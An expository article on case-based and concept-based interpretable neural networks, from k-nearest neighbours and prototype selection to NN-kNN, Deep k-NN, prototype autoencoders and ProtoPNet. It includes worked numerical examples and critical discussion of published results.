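# Case-based and concept-based interpretable neural networks

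## Nearest neighbours, prototypes and concepts

Case-based and concept-based neural networks are classifiers that base their predictions on comparisons a person can inspect. A case-based network compares each input with stored examples, or with parts of examples. A concept-based network scores the input on properties with human names, such as "striped wing", and uses the scores to determine the class. An ordinary neural network computes its answer through millions of multiplications and additions, with no intermediate step that a person could interpret and disagree with.

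Case-based reasoning means solving a new problem with the known solutions of similar past ones, and researchers in artificial intelligence have worked on it since the 1980s. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, give the example of an ornithologist who compares particular features of a bird with those of known species. The simplest version in machine learning is k-nearest neighbours (k-NN), which dates back to work by Fix and Hodges in 1951. The classifier stores every labelled example, finds the k closest to a new input, and returns the most common class among them.

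Suppose someone has measured five birds on two scales, one for the wing and one for the bill, and wants to classify a sixth bird that measures (3, 2). The straight-line distance between two birds is the square root of the sum of their squared differences on each scale.

| Stored bird | Measurements | Distance from (3, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Finch | (3, 3) | 1.00 |
| Sparrow | (2, 1) | 1.41 |
| Sparrow | (1, 2) | 2.00 |
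| Sparrow | (1, 0) | 2.83 |
| Finch | (6, 5) | 4.24 |

With k = 3, the neighbours are one finch and two sparrows, so the method classifies the new bird as a sparrow by two votes to one. With k = 1, it would have chosen finch, so the effect of k is easy to see. The three neighbours and the vote count fully explain what the method does after computing the distances. Someone who doubts the finch's label can remove that bird and count again.

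Distances based on two well-chosen measurements can reflect similarity, but distances between the raw pixels of photographs often do not. Shifting a picture of a sparrow slightly to the left changes nearly every pixel value, though the bird is the same. Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009), in *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, examined the failures of earlier systems for deciding whether two photographs show the same person. They found that small changes in pose, expression or lighting could make these systems mistake one person for two. For handwritten digits, Simard, Le Cun and Denker (1993) designed "tangent distance" by hand to discount differences in thickness and orientation. Bien and Tibshirani (2011), in *Prototype selection for interpretable classification*, report that the single-neighbour rule (1-NN) with this distance reached the lowest error of any method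 on a standard set of postal digits. But designing a distance this way requires listing the variations to discount, and for birds that list would be very long.

Rudin and colleagues also object that k-NN can be slow on large collections, because finding the neighbours can take many distance computations, and that the nearest example may represent its class poorly. For example, if the closest stored image of a sparrow is of a juvenile half hidden behind a branch, showing it to someone explains very little.

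### Fewer cases

Prototype methods reduce the collection to a few typical cases and compare each input only with those. In learning vector quantization, which Teuvo Kohonen developed, each class has one or more prototypes, and a new input gets the class of the nearest prototype. Training goes through the labelled examples one at a time and updates the prototype p nearest to each example x. The update is p ← p + η(x − p) when their classes agree and p ← p − η(x − p) when they differ, where η is a small step size. With η = 0.1, an example at (4, 2) moves a prototype of the same class from (2, 2) to (2.2, 2).

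After thousands of such small adjustments, the prototype no longer matches any measured bird. This flexibility can lower the error rate, but Bien and Tibshirani argue that it makes the method less useful for understanding the data. If each example is an English word, a reader learns almost nothing from a blend of several hundred words.

Their own method chooses its prototypes from the training examples. It draws a ball of radius ε around each candidate and looks for the set of prototypes with the smallest total penalty. This total is the number of training points that lie in no ball of their own class, plus the number of times a ball of another class covers a point, plus a small penalty λ for each prototype. Finding the exact minimum is infeasible for large collections, so a greedy algorithm at each step adds the prototype that reduces the total penalty most.

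On 7,291 training images of postal digits, the first prototype Bien and Tibshirani's method picked was a "1" whose ball covered 986 of the 1,005 ones and four images of other digits. The most accurate solution kept seven ones as prototypes and 661 of the 731 twos, which makes sense given how little people vary in writing a "1". That solution misclassified 2.49% of the test images, compared with 3.09% for 1-NN. The gap deserves little weight because Bien and Tibshirani chose the solution with the lowest test error, which they acknowledge biases the result in their favour, and because Hastie and Simard had earlier measured 2.6% for 1-NN on the same data.

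The winning set held 3,372 prototypes, nearly half the training images, and every prototype after the 458th covered no new image except itself. A person can look through the first 88, which the paper prints on one page, but the accuracy figure is for all 3,372.

Both methods still compare whole cases, although a typical case is usually typical only in some respects. *The Bayesian Case Model* (Kim, Rudin and Shah, 2015) sorts cases into clusters without using class labels, and describes each cluster by one real case, the prototype, and a set of features that matter. On those features, the cluster's members tend to share the prototype's values. The model gives the prototype's value a prior weight of λ(1 + c) and every other value a weight of λ, where λ and c are here constants that set how strong this tendency is. With λ = 1, c = 50 and three possible colours, the expected share of the prototype's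 colour is 51/53, or about 96%. If colour does not matter to the cluster, the expected share of each colour is a third. In a collection of recipes, one prototype was "Generic Chili Recipe", and the features that mattered were beer, chili powder and tomato. A recipe can also take some of its features from one cluster and some from another.

Kim and colleagues tested the prototypes on 24 people, who assigned recipes to clusters from the ingredients alone. The participants got 85.9% right when they saw the ingredients of each cluster's prototype, and 71.3% when they saw the top ingredients from a standard topic model, which represents a cluster by probabilities. They took about the same time with both. They did not see which features mattered, so the result supports showing a real case but gives no evidence about the rest of the design. They also reported no preference for the format that had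 helped them, which is a reason to distrust studies that only ask people which explanation they like.

To classify with the model, Kim and colleagues passed each case's mixture of clusters to a separate linear classifier with learned weights, instead of taking a plain vote.

### Named properties

The other remedy changes how the system describes a case. In *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009) wanted to recognise animals for which they had no training photographs. *Zero-Shot Learning* (2017) describes early methods of this sort as working in two stages. They predict the attributes of an image, then search for the class with the most similar set of attributes. A system trained without photographs of zebras can learn "striped" from tigers and "hoofed" from horses, then use a table of animals and their attributes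 to identify a zebra.

Lampert and colleagues assembled a dataset for the purpose, Animals with Attributes. According to ISTA's download page, *A dataset for Attribute Based Classification* (2009), it holds 30,475 images of 50 kinds of animal, with 85 attribute values for each kind. Every image of a kind gets the same values, so a horse standing in tall grass is labelled "hoofed" even if its hooves are hidden. A classifier trained on these labels may therefore learn to predict "hoofed" from the mane.

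Kumar and colleagues applied attributes to faces in the same year. They trained 65 classifiers, for properties from "eyeglasses" to "round jaw", and compared two photographs by their lists of scores. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, a benchmark of uncontrolled photographs, this cut the best previous error rate by 23.92%. The classifiers' accuracy on held-out images ranged from 64.49% for wavy hair to 95.50% for whether the photograph was in colour. Labels were the main constraint. The group paid online workers, kept only the labels on which three of them agreed, and collected over 125,000 labels in a month for less than $5,000.

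Many cues to a person's identity have no concise name, however. For these, Kumar and colleagues built "simile" classifiers, which score how closely a region of the face, such as the mouth, resembles that of one of 60 reference people. Similes alone cut the error by 26.34%, and attributes and similes together cut it by 31.68%. A simile is close to being a prototype for part of a face, so this 2009 system already used both cases and named properties. Its last stage was much harder to follow, because a support vector machine with a curved decision boundary took in the differences and products of all the scores. A person could read that both faces scored high on "bangs", but could not easily tell how much that had affected the result.

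Later work mostly calls such properties concepts, and it relies heavily on CUB-200-2011 (CUB), a dataset of photographs of 200 bird species with labels for parts and attributes. CUB suits both case-based and concept-based networks. The part labels let researchers check whether a match that should concern the head falls on the head, and the attribute labels supply ready-made concepts. *A Large-scale Attribute Dataset for Zero-shot Learning* (2018) lists CUB among the widely used test sets and criticises such collections for having too few images and attributes. Birds are also a convenient subject because birdwatchers had already named the useful features.

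### Encoder and final step

Deep learning replaces the hand-made distance with a learned one. The encoder is the part of a network that turns an input into a list or grid of numbers for comparison, and the latent space is the space in which those numbers are coordinates. Training adjusts the encoder until inputs that belong together land close together. Rudin and colleagues point out that this is mathematically the same as learning a distance for k-NN. If φ(x) is the encoder's output for input x, then

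d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖

is a distance between the original inputs, and k-NN in the latent space is ordinary k-NN under d. Salakhutdinov and Hinton trained a deep network for this purpose in 2007. A person can still look at the neighbours and count the vote. What that person can no longer do is work out why two photographs are close, since the reason lies inside φ.

The final step is the function that turns comparisons into a class. In many networks it is a linear layer, which multiplies each incoming score by a learned weight, one weight for each pairing of score and class, and adds up the products. Take a bird that scores 2 on "streaked breast" and 1 on "yellow wing bar". Suppose the weights for sparrow are 1.5 and −0.5, and those for finch 0.5 and 0.5. The totals are

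sparrow: 1.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 2.5

finch: 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5

These raw totals are the logits. The softmax function converts them into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Here that gives 12.18 / (12.18 + 4.48), or 73%, for sparrow and 27% for finch.

The arithmetic is short, but it is no longer a vote, because the yellow wing bar counts against sparrow as well as for finch. If its score rose from 1 to 2, both logits would equal 2.0 and the classes would tie. A reader can keep track of two scores and two classes, but with 1,000 scores and 200 classes the layer has 200,000 weights. Researchers are therefore interested in sparse layers, in which most weights are zero and only a few scores affect each class.

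### Built in or added afterwards

Case-based and concept-based networks would be unnecessary if people could reliably explain an ordinary network after training it. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people should stop trying to do this for high-stakes decisions and instead use models that are interpretable by design, in which the explanation is part of the computation. She and her colleagues argue that an explanation added afterwards only approximates the model and must be wrong somewhere, since a perfect one could replace the model. So when an explanation looks wrong, the user cannot tell whether the mistake is in the model or the explanation.

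Rudin and colleagues' main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica approximated the score, found that race mattered in the approximation, and concluded that race mattered in COMPAS beyond its link with age and criminal history. Rudin and colleagues call this inference faulty because a variable can matter in an approximation without mattering in the original. For images, the explanation added to a model is usually a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that a prediction used. They compare this to an estate agent who says only that a house's price comes from its roof and backyard, whereas a better agent would show comparable houses.

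The other half of the argument is the empirical claim that choosing an interpretable model loses little accuracy. For many problems, many different models perform about equally well, and some of them are likely to be interpretable. The evidence is good for tables of meaningful variables, where COMPAS seems to be no more accurate than a small decision tree. For photographs, the evidence was weaker in 2021 and came from half a dozen papers, some of them by Rudin and colleagues. They also concede that sparsity, unlike interpretability in general, almost always reduces accuracy somewhat. This matters for any network that tries to keep its final step short.

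A harder objection is that the encoder stays opaque in these networks too. Rudin and colleagues accept this, but answer that a person who cannot follow the path from pixels to a feature may still be able to check by eye that the feature is there. Their case for interpretable networks in vision depends heavily on that check, and experiments are needed to show whether people can do it. Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025) raise a related concern in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* about networks that compute each feature's contribution as they predict. They warn that this structure does not make the contributions meaningful, because without further constraints the values inside can encode spurious correlations.

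An explanation of this kind can therefore fail at several points, both in ProtoPNet, which matches parts of images, and in a concept bottleneck model, which predicts from scores for named concepts. To find where it fails, one can ask what the system compares, how it computes similarity, and how it turns the comparisons into a prediction.

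## Two networks that compare whole cases

Once an encoder supplies the distances, the designer must decide how the stored cases determine the class. NN-kNN, a neural network modelled on k-NN, stores real training examples, each of which votes only for its own class, with learned weights. The digit classifier in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) instead stores 15 learned prototypes, each of which can count for or against each of the ten digits. Both systems compare whole images, so they differ mainly in how hard the final step is to follow.

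### A network modelled on k-NN

Ye, Leake and colleagues (2024) introduced NN-kNN, a neural network for case-based reasoning (CBR), in *Network Implementation of CBR*. They wanted a network that could be trained with standard methods, but whose decisions a person could explain using only the input features, the nearest neighbours and the weights on both. *Run Like a Neural Network, Explain Like k-Nearest Neighbor* (Ye, Leake and colleagues, 2025) revised the design for larger datasets.

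In the revised version, the network first draws a sample of stored cases from every class. An encoder turns the new input and each sampled case into a list of features. For each feature, the network computes the distance between the input and the case, which for single numbers is the absolute difference. It multiplies these distances by feature weights and adds up the products to get a total distance D. The total determines the case's activation, a number between 0 and 1:

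activation = σ(8(b − D)/B − 4), where σ(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ)

Each case has its own range b, which starts at B, a value shared by all cases, and changes during training. Finally, the network multiplies each case's activation by a weight for that case, adds the result to the total for the case's class, and predicts the class with the highest total.

We can use the five birds from the k-NN example and the new bird at (3, 2), setting every weight to 1 and both ranges to 4.

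| Stored bird | Measurements | Total distance D | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finch | (3, 3) | 1 | 0.88 |
| Sparrow | (2, 1) | 2 | 0.50 |
| Sparrow | (1, 2) | 2 | 0.50 |
| Sparrow | (1, 0) | 4 | 0.02 |
| Finch | (6, 5) | 6 | 0.00 |

Sparrow wins by 1.02 to 0.88, as in the plain vote with k = 3. But if training had raised the nearest finch's case weight to 1.2, that bird would contribute 1.06 and finch would win. Raising the feature weight for the wing to 1.5 would also make finch win, because the nearest finch matches the new bird's wing exactly and the sparrows do not. The network learns the feature weights, case weights and ranges during training, which can adjust the encoder at the same time, so the distance is learned as well.

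NN-kNN uses k only to choose B, which Ye and colleagues set to the average distance from a case to its k-th nearest neighbour. Ordinary k-NN returns k neighbours even if the input resembles nothing in the collection. For such an input, all the activations in NN-kNN would be close to zero. A user who looked at them would see that no case was a close match, but the network would still choose the class with the highest total.

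NN-kNN therefore has the form of k-NN but can give different answers. *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (2025) instead describes how to rewrite a two-class k-NN classifier as a three-layer network with exactly the same decision boundary. The network is used to calculate how much each input feature contributed to a k-NN prediction, without changing the vote.

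### What the 2025 version changed

The 2024 version compared each input with every stored case, using the raw features. Its cases either shared one set of feature weights or each had a separate set. Shared weights can miss local patterns, and separate weights can overfit to chance patterns in the training data. The 2025 version added the sampling and the encoder. Instead of using one shared set or a separate set for each case, it learns a small number w of shared weight sets, and each case combines them using its own w coefficients.

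With 50,000 stored images and 128 features per image, a separate set of weights for each image would require 6.4 million weights. Four shared sets and their coefficients require about 200,000 numbers. A negative weight would bring two cases closer together when they differ more in a feature, so the network passes the shared weights through a function that shrinks negative values almost to zero. The printed formula does not restrict the coefficients, however, so a negative coefficient could still have the same effect.

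Ye and colleagues used an artificial dataset called Zebra (b) to test whether local weights matter. Each point has two coordinates, x and y, and the two classes form alternating stripes. The class depends only on x where x is below 100, and only on y elsewhere. The revised network reached at most 76.4% with one set of weights and 93.2% with four, compared with 67.3% for an ordinary network with four hidden layers. The 2024 version reached 96.8%, so the revised network's smaller parameter count hurt performance here.

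In the original paper, NN-kNN made no more errors than the networks and k-NN variants it was compared with. The 2025 results are more mixed. On Balance, a small three-class table of measurements, the ordinary network reached 99.4% accuracy and neither version of NN-kNN exceeded 95.2%. Accuracy also depended on the starting range. On Wine, another small table, basing B on the fifth neighbour instead of the first lowered accuracy from 97.2% to 84.3%.

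For images, the group used CIFAR-10, which has ten classes such as aeroplanes, frogs and cats, and SVHN, which has house-number digits from street scenes. Their ordinary network was small, with two convolutional layers (layers that apply the same pattern detectors across the image) and a layer that outputs 128 features. They used everything before its final step as the encoder. In the table, "frozen" means that they trained the encoder inside the ordinary network and then left it unchanged.

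| Method | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 68.9% | 87.5% |
| NN-kNN trained with its encoder, 500 cases | 68.8% | 86.7% |
| NN-kNN trained with its encoder, 2,000 cases | 67.5% | 84.1% |
| NN-kNN, frozen encoder | 58.5% | 75.0% |
| k-NN, frozen encoder | 64.7% | 86.9% |
| k-NN on raw pixels | 33.9% | 46.9% |

Most of the improvement over raw pixels comes from the encoder. On SVHN, plain k-NN with a frozen encoder did as well as the best version of NN-kNN and came within a point of the ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, NN-kNN beat plain k-NN by about four points, but only when it trained its encoder too. The table has no row for plain k-NN on that retrained encoder, so the gain may come entirely from better features rather than from the learned weights. With the frozen encoder, the learned weights did worse than plain k-NN on both datasets. Ye and colleagues attribute this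 to overfitting, to features that were not trained for comparing cases, and to the sample of 500 cases, since plain k-NN could search all the training images.

These accuracies are probably somewhat too high, because the group used accuracy on the test images to decide when to stop training each model and reported only the best values of k. If the network draws a new sample each time it runs, it can also compare the same photograph with different cases, which changes the explanation. When two classes are nearly tied, the predicted class can change too.

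Users see only the most activated cases, which can mislead them. Ye and colleagues describe some correct predictions in which the most activated cases belong to the wrong class, and the right class wins because its other cases add up to more. In their experiment on film reviews, the network correctly rates the sentence "I loved looking at this movie" as positive, the second-highest of five grades. The two cases that explain the rating are "I loved this film", graded very positive, with an activation of 0.47, and a sarcastic sentence graded negative, with an activation of 0.17. Neither case contributed to the winning grade, because a case adds only to its own class's total. Ye and colleagues call this kind of explanation intuitive, and it does look reasonable, but this example is more misleading than they acknowledge. They had not yet tested the explanations formally.

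### Neighbours at every layer

*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) trains a network in the usual way and changes only how it predicts. The method records the output of every layer for every training example. For a new input, it finds the 75 training examples with the most similar outputs at each layer and collects their labels, so a network with four layers yields 300 labels. For each class, it then counts the labels that disagree. If 280 of the 300 labels are 7, the count for 7 is 20.

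The method then compares that count with the counts for a separate calibration set, which for handwritten digits had 750 labelled images. A class's score is the fraction of calibration images whose count is at least as high. The class with the highest score is the prediction, and Papernot and McDaniel call its score the prediction's credibility. Every class is judged on the same 300 neighbours, drawn from all layers, so the class with the fewest disagreeing labels is the most common label among them. Ties aside, the method therefore predicts the most common label, and the calibration set affects only the credibility.

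This plain vote was about as accurate as the underlying networks, reaching 99.1% on handwritten digits and 90.9% on SVHN, compared with their 99.2% and 90.6%. Credibility was useful as a warning. When Papernot and McDaniel gave the digit classifier pictures of letters, its average credibility was 6%, while the ordinary network's softmax gave its chosen digits an average probability of 33%. They also looked for test images where the method's prediction had high credibility but differed from the official label, and found several with wrong or ambiguous labels, including a 4 labelled as a 9.

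NN-kNN learns how much each case counts, whereas here hundreds of neighbours count equally. Checking one digit could mean looking at 300 images, so in practice a person sees only a selection. Papernot and McDaniel displayed ten neighbours from the last hidden layer for a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football, which a standard image classifier had labelled "basketball". All ten came from the predicted class and showed basketball players, seven black and three white, often with a ball in the air. An earlier study had pointed to skin colour as the cause of the error, and the neighbours suggested that the ball mattered too. To test this, Papernot and McDaniel cropped out the ball, and the prediction changed to "racket".

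### Fifteen prototypes for ten digits

Li and colleagues shortened the list of cases by learning a few prototypes. Their main experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. The network contains an autoencoder, which is an encoder joined to a decoder that tries to rebuild the original image from the encoder's output. Here the encoder reduces an image's 784 pixel values to 40 numbers. The next layer, the prototype layer, stores 15 prototypes of 40 numbers each and computes the squared distance from the encoded image z to each of them:

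dⱼ = ‖z − pⱼ‖²

A linear layer and softmax then turn the 15 distances into a probability for each digit. The prototypes lie in the same latent space as the encoded images, so the decoder can turn them into pictures too.

In a simple special case, each class has one prototype, with a weight of −1 for its own class and 0 for the others. Each class's logit is then the negative of the distance to its prototype, so the network predicts the class of the nearest prototype. Li and colleagues instead learn the weights during training, because a designer usually does not know how many prototypes each class needs.

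Training minimises a loss with four parts:

L = E + λR + λ₁R₁ + λ₂R₂

E is the cross-entropy, the usual penalty for giving the correct class a low probability. R is the average squared difference between an image and its reconstruction, and lowering it makes the decoder's pictures more faithful. The other two parts concern the m prototypes and the n training images, where f(xᵢ) is the encoded form of image xᵢ:

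R₁ = (1/m) Σⱼ minᵢ ‖pⱼ − f(xᵢ)‖²

R₂ = (1/n) Σᵢ minⱼ ‖f(xᵢ) − pⱼ‖²

R₁ pulls every prototype towards at least one training image, and R₂ pulls every training image towards at least one prototype. The network needs both, as a one-dimensional latent space with three encoded images at 0, 1 and 10 shows. Prototypes at 0 and 1 give a perfect R₁ of zero, but neither represents the image at 10, and R₂ is 27. Moving the prototypes to 0.5 and 10 raises R₁ only to 0.125 and lowers R₂ to about 0.17. R₁ also partly meets Bien and Tibshirani's objection to prototypes that drift away from every real case, though a prototype can still stay a small distance from the nearest image, and each training step searches only a random batch of 250 images.

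Li and colleagues tested R₁ and R₂ on computer-rendered cars, where the task was to identify which of 11 angles a car was seen from. Without R₁, the decoded prototypes did not look like real images. Without R₂, they looked real, but some were near-duplicates and they did not cover the full range of images. The researchers judged this by eye on one dataset, but the results fit what the formulas predict.

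On the 10,000 MNIST test images, the network reached 99.22% accuracy. Replacing the prototype layer with an ordinary layer gave 99.24%, and removing the decoder as well gave 99.23%. These differences amount to one or two images, so using prototypes barely lowered accuracy. MNIST is too easy for this result to tell us much about harder problems, because almost any competent network gets nearly every digit right. On the cars, the prototype network reached 93.5% and an ordinary one 94.2%, a difference of one image out of 154.

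### The "2" that also stands for 7 and 8

The weights are harder to read than the pictures because the linear layer receives distances, so a prototype favours a class through a negative weight. The prototype that looks like a 0 has a weight of −25.66 for the class 0. An image far from it gets a large negative contribution to its logit for 0, which nearly rules that digit out. Classification works largely by this kind of elimination, and the correct digit is the one whose logit is lowered least. A prototype at distance zero contributes nothing to any logit, so the closest match, which a user would naturally look at first, has the least direct effect on the result. Most of each logit comes from prototypes that do not resemble the image.

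For 14 of the 15 prototypes, the most negative weight belongs to the digit the picture resembles. The other prototype looks like a 2, but its weight for 2 is only −2.69, while its weights for 7 and 8 are −4.82 and −4.14. Li and colleagues describe it as shared by the three classes. Covering the tail of the 2 makes it look like a 7, and joining its upper left end to its lower right end makes it look like an 8. An image far from this prototype is unlikely to be a 2, 7 or 8.

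An image close to it could be any of them, depending on the other distances. The table below combines the published weights for three of the prototypes with invented distances.

| Prototype | Squared distance | Added to logit for 2 | Added to logit for 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared "2" | 0.2 | −0.54 | −0.96 |
| Another "2" | 2.0 | −26.62 | +3.18 |
| "7" | 0.5 | +1.82 | −11.18 |
| Total | | −25.34 | −8.96 |

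The prototype nearest the image looks like a 2, but the network would predict 7 by a wide margin. The image's distance from a more typical 2, shown in the second row, decides the prediction by nearly eliminating that class. A user who saw only the nearest prototype would wrongly expect the network to predict 2.

The table leaves out 12 prototypes, so it shows what the weights allow but not how often it happens. In the one prediction that Li and colleagues work through, for an image of a 6, the three nearest prototypes all look like sixes and the network gives 6 a probability of 99.99%. Most digits may well be like that. But a prototype can be partly shared between digits. One that looks like a 6 also has a weight of −5.52 for 0, so being sure about a given image requires checking its 15 distances against the 150 weights. NN-kNN avoids this difficulty because a stored sparrow can never add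 to the total for finch, but it has far more cases to add up.

### Why decoded prototypes fail on photographs

Li and colleagues tested digits, rendered cars and small grey pictures of clothing, and their decoder lost detail on the last two. The decoded cars all had the same average colour, and the decoded clothes lacked stripes, collars and texture. They took this as evidence that colour is irrelevant to a car's angle and that outline matters more than fine detail for clothing. They may be right, but the lost detail also means that a decoded picture shows something that appears in no training image.

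The squared error in R helps explain the loss. Suppose half the cars are red and half are blue, and the encoded image does not record which. If red is (1, 0, 0) and blue is (0, 0, 1), a decoder that paints every car red has a squared error of 0 on half the cars and 2 on the rest, for an average of 1. Painting every car purple, at (0.5, 0, 0.5), lowers the average to 0.5, the minimum possible, even though no car is purple.

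This kind of averaging does little harm to a digit on a blank background, because the image has little detail. A photograph of a sparrow also contains a branch, leaves, and a particular light and pose. Where the encoder drops these details, the decoder fills in a blurred average. The bird's own markings may disappear too, because a pale wing bar that covers 1% of the pixels can have only a small effect on the reconstruction error, even if it distinguishes two species.

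Making λ larger would force the encoder to keep more detail, but the network uses the same encoded image to measure distances. If the encoder has to record the branch and the leaves, two sparrows on different branches move further apart, and the comparison has some of the same faults as comparing raw pixels. Improving the pictures can therefore make the distances worse, and this conflict grows as images contain more detail that is irrelevant to the class. A more powerful decoder could produce sharper pictures, but it would have to add details missing from the encoding, and a user could not tell which details the prototype contained.

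Showing the nearest real training image avoids the blur, but with a whole photograph, the user still has to guess whether the match is based on the bird's wing, its pose or the branch. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) compares parts of images instead.

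## ProtoPNet and the comparison of image parts

Chen and colleagues presented the finished version of their network in 2019 as ProtoPNet, short for prototypical part network. It compares small regions of a new photograph with small regions of training photographs, and they tested it mainly on the 200 bird species in CUB. The training labels give only the species of each bird, not where the head or wing is or which parts are worth comparing.

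### From a photograph to 2,000 scores

The encoder is a standard image-recognition network without its final layers. Chen and colleagues tried six such networks from the VGG, ResNet and DenseNet families, all already trained to recognise everyday objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They added two layers, the last of which limits every output to between 0 and 1. The encoder turns a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a 7 by 7 grid, with a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers at each position. Each of these 49 lists is a latent patch, which represents a region of the photograph.

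ProtoPNet stores ten prototypes for each species, or 2,000 in total. A prototype is a list of the same length as a latent patch, so the network can compute the straight-line distance d between the two. It compares every prototype with all 49 patches, which takes 98,000 comparisons, and converts each distance into a similarity score:

similarity = log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε))

The logarithm is the natural one, and ε is a tiny constant that keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. Leaving ε out, some typical values are:

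| Distance d | Similarity score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 1.61 |
| 0.25 | 2.83 |
| 0.125 | 4.17 |

The formula heavily rewards very close matches, since halving a short distance adds more than a point to the score, while all distant patches score close to zero.

For each prototype, the network keeps only the highest of the 49 scores, which measures how closely the prototype matches the most similar region of the photograph. This step discards the region's position, so rearranging the 49 latent patches would leave all 2,000 scores unchanged. The comparison therefore does not require the matched head to be above the matched belly.

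In the example that Chen and colleagues use to introduce the architecture, the input is a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow. A prototype for that species' head scores 3.954, and one for the head of a Brewer's sparrow, a similar species, scores 1.447. Solving the formula for the distance gives

d² = (1 − εeˢ)/(eˢ − 1)

where s is the score. The exact value of ε hardly matters here. No score can exceed log(1/ε), and one prototype in another of their examples scores 6.499, so ε can be at most about 0.0015. For any value up to that limit, the clay-coloured head is at a distance of 0.13 to 0.14 and the Brewer's head at about 0.55, roughly four times as far.

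Both distances are short compared with the largest possible distance, which is about 11.3 for patches of 128 numbers. A distance of 0.14 corresponds to a typical difference of 0.012 in each number, and the distance for the Brewer's head corresponds to 0.05. The network distinguishes these two sparrows by small differences in numbers that have no individual meaning to a person.

A final linear layer turns the 2,000 similarity scores into a logit for each species. In the sparrow example, the clay-coloured sparrow gets a logit of 27.895. The other four species in the diagram get between 4.738 and 5.662, including the black-footed albatross, a large seabird. Ten similarity scores of about 0.5, which correspond to distances of about 1.2, are enough to produce a logit in this range. Similarity scores are always positive, so even poor matches add to the logit. Like NN-kNN, ProtoPNet would choose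 a class for a photograph of a car.

### Training in three stages

In the first stage of training, gradient descent adjusts the encoder and the prototypes together. It minimises the loss

L = E + λ₁C + λ₂S

where E is the cross-entropy, C is a cluster cost and S is a separation cost. For n training photographs,

C = (1/n) Σᵢ min ‖z − p‖², over the patches z of photograph i and the prototypes p of its own species

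S = −(1/n) Σᵢ min ‖z − p‖², over the patches z of photograph i and the prototypes p of all other species

Lowering C moves at least one patch of each photograph closer to a prototype of the correct species, while lowering S moves the photograph's patches away from the prototypes of other species. If the two sparrow heads above were the closest matches of each kind, that photograph would contribute about 0.02 to the average in C and −0.31 to the average in S.

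The cluster cost works like R₂ in Li and colleagues' digit classifier, but it applies to patches and only to prototypes of the correct species. An image satisfies it if one of its patches closely matches any of the species' ten prototypes. Neither this cost nor the separation cost makes the prototypes of a species differ from each other, so several could represent the same wing bar, and the network would count that wing bar several times.

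During this stage, Chen and colleagues fix the weights of the linear layer. Each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other species. They chose the negative weights so that a sparrow photograph with a patch close to a finch prototype would get a lower probability of being a sparrow.

The negative weights actually make no difference of their own. Let Tₖ be the total of the ten similarity scores for species k, and T the total of all 2,000. The logit for species k is then

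Tₖ − 0.5(T − Tₖ) = 1.5Tₖ − 0.5T

The last term is the same for every species, so it cancels in the softmax, and weights of 1.5 and 0 would give the same probabilities. A close match with a finch prototype would still make sparrow less likely, because it would raise the logit for finch. At this stage, ProtoPNet predicts the species whose ten prototypes have the highest total similarity.

The second stage is projection, which replaces each prototype with the nearest latent patch from any training photograph of the same species. CUB has about 30 training photographs per species, so projection compares each prototype with around 1,470 patches. The *ProtoPNet* code package, by Chen, Li and colleagues, adds altered copies of the photographs to the training set but uses only the unaltered ones for projection.

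Projection solves the problem of blurred pictures that Li and colleagues had. It makes each prototype identical to the encoder's output for one region of a real photograph, so a user can look at that region without a decoder. However, a prototype can no longer settle at the point that would classify best.

The third stage adjusts only the linear layer. It minimises

E + λ Σ |w|

where the sum covers the weights between prototypes and species other than their own. This penalty pushes most of those weights to nearly zero. Chen and colleagues wanted to avoid reasoning of the form "this bird is a sparrow because it does not look like a finch", which is close to how the digit classifier works. With the encoder and prototypes fixed, the problem is convex, which means that gradient descent cannot get stuck in a solution that is worse than the best one. The pictures of the prototypes also stay valid,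 since nothing in the latent space moves.

### How far the projection theorem reaches

By the time of projection, the encoder has adapted to the old prototypes, so moving them could change the network's predictions. Chen and colleagues prove a bound on this effect for photographs that the network classified correctly before projection.

Let b be a prototype before projection and a the same prototype afterwards, and let z be the photograph's nearest patch to b. The theorem assumes that z is also the nearest patch to a. It assumes that every species has the same number m′ of prototypes, and that the weights are 1 within a species and 0 between species. It also requires some number δ between 0 and 1 that satisfies two conditions:

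- For every prototype of the correct species, ‖a − b‖ ≤ (√(1 + δ) − 1)‖z − b‖ and ‖z − b‖ ≤ √(1 − δ).
- For every other prototype, ‖a − b‖ ≤ θ‖z − b‖ − √ε, where θ is the smaller of √(1 + δ) − 1 and 1 − 1/√(2 − δ).

The logit for the correct species can then fall by at most

Δ = m′ log((1 + δ)(2 − δ))

and every other logit can rise by at most Δ. If the correct species was ahead by at least 2Δ, the prediction stays the same.

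The product (1 + δ)(2 − δ) lies between 2 and 2.25. With ten prototypes per species, each logit can therefore change by up to about 6.9 to 8.1, depending on δ, and the theorem covers only predictions with a lead of at least about 14 to 16. In the 2018 version of the paper, a network with 12 prototypes per species correctly identified a Lincoln's sparrow with 22.749 points, against 14.891 for Henslow's sparrow. This lead of 7.9 is less than half the minimum of 16.6 that the theorem requires with 12 prototypes. The published points come from the finished network, so they are only a rough guide to the leads before projection. But they suggest that the guarantee may not cover similar species, which a small change is most likely to confuse.

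The conditions on distance are strict as well. With δ = 0.5, each of the ten prototypes of the correct species must lie within 0.71 of some patch in the photograph, and projection can move the prototype by at most 22% of its distance from that patch. For a match as close as the clay-coloured sparrow's head, the limit is about 0.03. A photograph of a bird with its head hidden behind a leaf could easily fail the first condition, because the head prototypes may have nothing similar to match.

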